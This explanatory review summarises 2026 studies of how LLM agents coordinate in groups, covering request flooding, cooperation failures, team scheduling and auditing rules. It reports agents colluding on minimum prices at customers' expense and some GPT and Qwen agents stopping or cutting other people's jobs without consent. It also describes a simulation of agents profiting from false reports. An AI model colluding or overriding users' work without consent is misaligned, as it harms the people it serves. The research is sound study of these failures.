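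Similarity did much more harm when capacity was limited. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system that could accept only a limited number. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily help here. An agent might foresee the flood of requests, but if it alone asked less often, it would probably lose its place to the others. The agents need a limit that applies to all of them, or a way to agree on one. Anthropic suggests a central forum, but thinks its success would depend on the agents' motives and instructions, and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

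In a pricing game, three to eight agents bought goods at the same cost and sold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also match if they undercut each other down to cost. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the agents were still colluding. If they were, the collusion benefited the agents at customers' expense, so more capable agents might well become better at it.

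Similarity can help when agents have to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports on games in which copies of one model each chose once, without communicating. In most two-player games, the copies scored higher than in equilibrium, especially when they needed to match, but the open models scored lower than in equilibrium when they needed to differ. Larger models did not reliably do better, and coordination was much less reliable in games with more players.

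Groups might find it easier to make different choices if their members took on different roles without anyone assigning them. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) tested whether agents do this in 208 runs, most of which were group chats about planning a food delivery app. In the main condition, the prompt told each agent only its own name and the others' names. Two other models labelled every message for behaviour such as leading, agreeing or proposing technical details. The study then compared the agents' behaviour profiles, using a measure on which 1 means the same mix of behaviour.

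Average similarity was 0.56 in groups of different models and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B. But mixing models didn't guarantee variety. Similarity in the mixed groups rose to 0.77 when the agents used their real model names, and to 0.89 when they had no prompt beyond the task.

The mixed groups also included a model that always returned an error. In 6 of the 21 main runs, other agents at least remarked on its absence, and sometimes they took over or redistributed its work. El Kandoussi sees this as a degree of built-in fault tolerance, but no agent responded in the other 15 runs, so a designer shouldn't count on it. The study measured how the agents behaved, not how good their plans were, so it supports mixing models to get more variety but doesn't show that the variety improves the work.

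### Agents that could help but don't

An agent may know how to cooperate and still not do it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this with a game in which agents lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model start with different pieces of information, and each task requires four pieces. Agents can see who holds each piece and ask for it, and the holder can send a copy. All ten have instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking, sending and submitting.

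Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, but the more capable o3 reached only 17%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, it reached 15%. So o3 could do the tasks, but it often failed to pass on information that its teammates had asked for.

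Across eight models from 2025, the correlation between general capability and performance in this game was only 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The result shows that a more capable model can cooperate less, but capability may still make a difference overall.

The remedy depended on why a model did poorly. Explicit instructions to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the performance of models that struggled with the task itself, while a small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information. A designer who looked only at the group's total wouldn't know which remedy to try.

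### Agents that serve different people

Many of the models in these experiments already have successors. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 77 scenarios where several people shared a resource. Either one agent served everyone, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other.

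The table shows average results for two of the models. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the maximum possible. The third row gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs altogether.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
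| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, where people placed a group order or booking, a single agent honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

Capability helped, as Opus 5 teams did better than Sonnet 5 teams in every row. But with the computing budget, a team of Opus 5 agents did no better than a single Sonnet 5 agent serving everyone, so changing how the work was organised mattered about as much as changing the model. Stronger models also didn't always lose less by working in a team. When facts about a patient arrived over several calls to the clinic, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 93% to 57%, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 70% to 45%.

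Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. As the number of people sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. This looks like diffusion of responsibility, although the larger teams also had different scenarios. Adding a lead with instructions to rank jobs by value raised the Claude teams' scores, and in groups of four and eight, the teams with a lead did better than one agent serving everyone.

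The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so a designer who measured only the total might choose a model that users would not want to share a system with.

Other fixes were specific to the setting. In the group orders, someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in its context only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a rerun without the block. Allowing only a lead agent to check out barely helped.

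At the clinic, three added instructions raised Opus 5 teams' scores from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. One instruction was a stricter rule about booking urgent patients the same day, so part of the gain probably came from clearer clinic policy rather than better teamwork.

Agents also still struggle to remember what has changed. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of three agents with different information tried to defuse a simulated bomb. With every model, teams succeeded less than half the time when they needed updated information that was no longer visible. They did much better when the information stayed visible, and designers can often arrange this.

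Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, which matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. Mythos 5.1 is a later version of the model that did well at pooling facts. Opus 5.5 may also do better in teams, but a designer would have to test it in a team to find out.

### Rules that a better model can replace

Some rules replace part of an agent's reasoning, and these may become unnecessary as models improve. Others give agents information they couldn't otherwise get, or change what agents gain from an action. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) directly compared better rules with better models.

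In one test, agents had to pick the right answer from 12 options, using clues on 16 cards divided among them. Software checked each agent's record of its cards and combined the records into a table for the agent that gave the final answer. An 8-billion-parameter model with this setup scored 58 percentage points higher than a 70-billion-parameter model that made the same number of calls without it.

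The small model's accuracy depended on how many of the clues the group received. It was right 26% of the time when three agents got two cards each, and always right when four agents got four cards each, which covered all 16. A stronger model still can't use clues it never receives, even though it can reason better about the ones it has.

In three other tests, the rules mainly helped with steps that a model could do for itself, such as working out which of several records was current. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from them, while DeepSeek V3.2 gained a lot. Each condition had only ten runs, but the contrast suggests that designers should recheck their rules when they upgrade a model and drop those that no longer help.

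Rules about incentives are less likely to become unnecessary. Han simulated agents that could profit from false reports. Auditing 10% of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 27% to 54%. If the audits couldn't tell true reports from false ones, even the harshest penalty had no effect. (The actual language models that Han tested never lied in 2,400 decisions, so the simulation is a better guide to how audits work than to how often agents lie.)

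A capable agent in the yard may no longer need a written procedure for unloading fish. But it still can't know how many other agents are about to choose bay A unless someone tells it, and an agent with private goals still gains by taking a sixth place there. The slot keeper's count and the barrier therefore remain useful.

Capable agents might write such rules themselves, but they would also have to use them. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed AI Village, which had grown to 27 agents. The agents wrote guides for newcomers but didn't point newcomers to them, and recorded lessons that they later had to learn again. Being able to search the project's history didn't solve the problem. These are one observer's impressions, not measurements, but they fit the results of the more controlled experiments.

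Anthropic found that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have motives and that a consensus can be wrong, but the models did not tend to act on this without prompting. In their survey, van Duijn and colleagues similarly conclude that models have real social knowledge but often need explicit roles or protocols to use it. Training might make using that knowledge a habit, but it could also teach the wrong habit. Training as subagents may already have made some models too ready to follow their peers.
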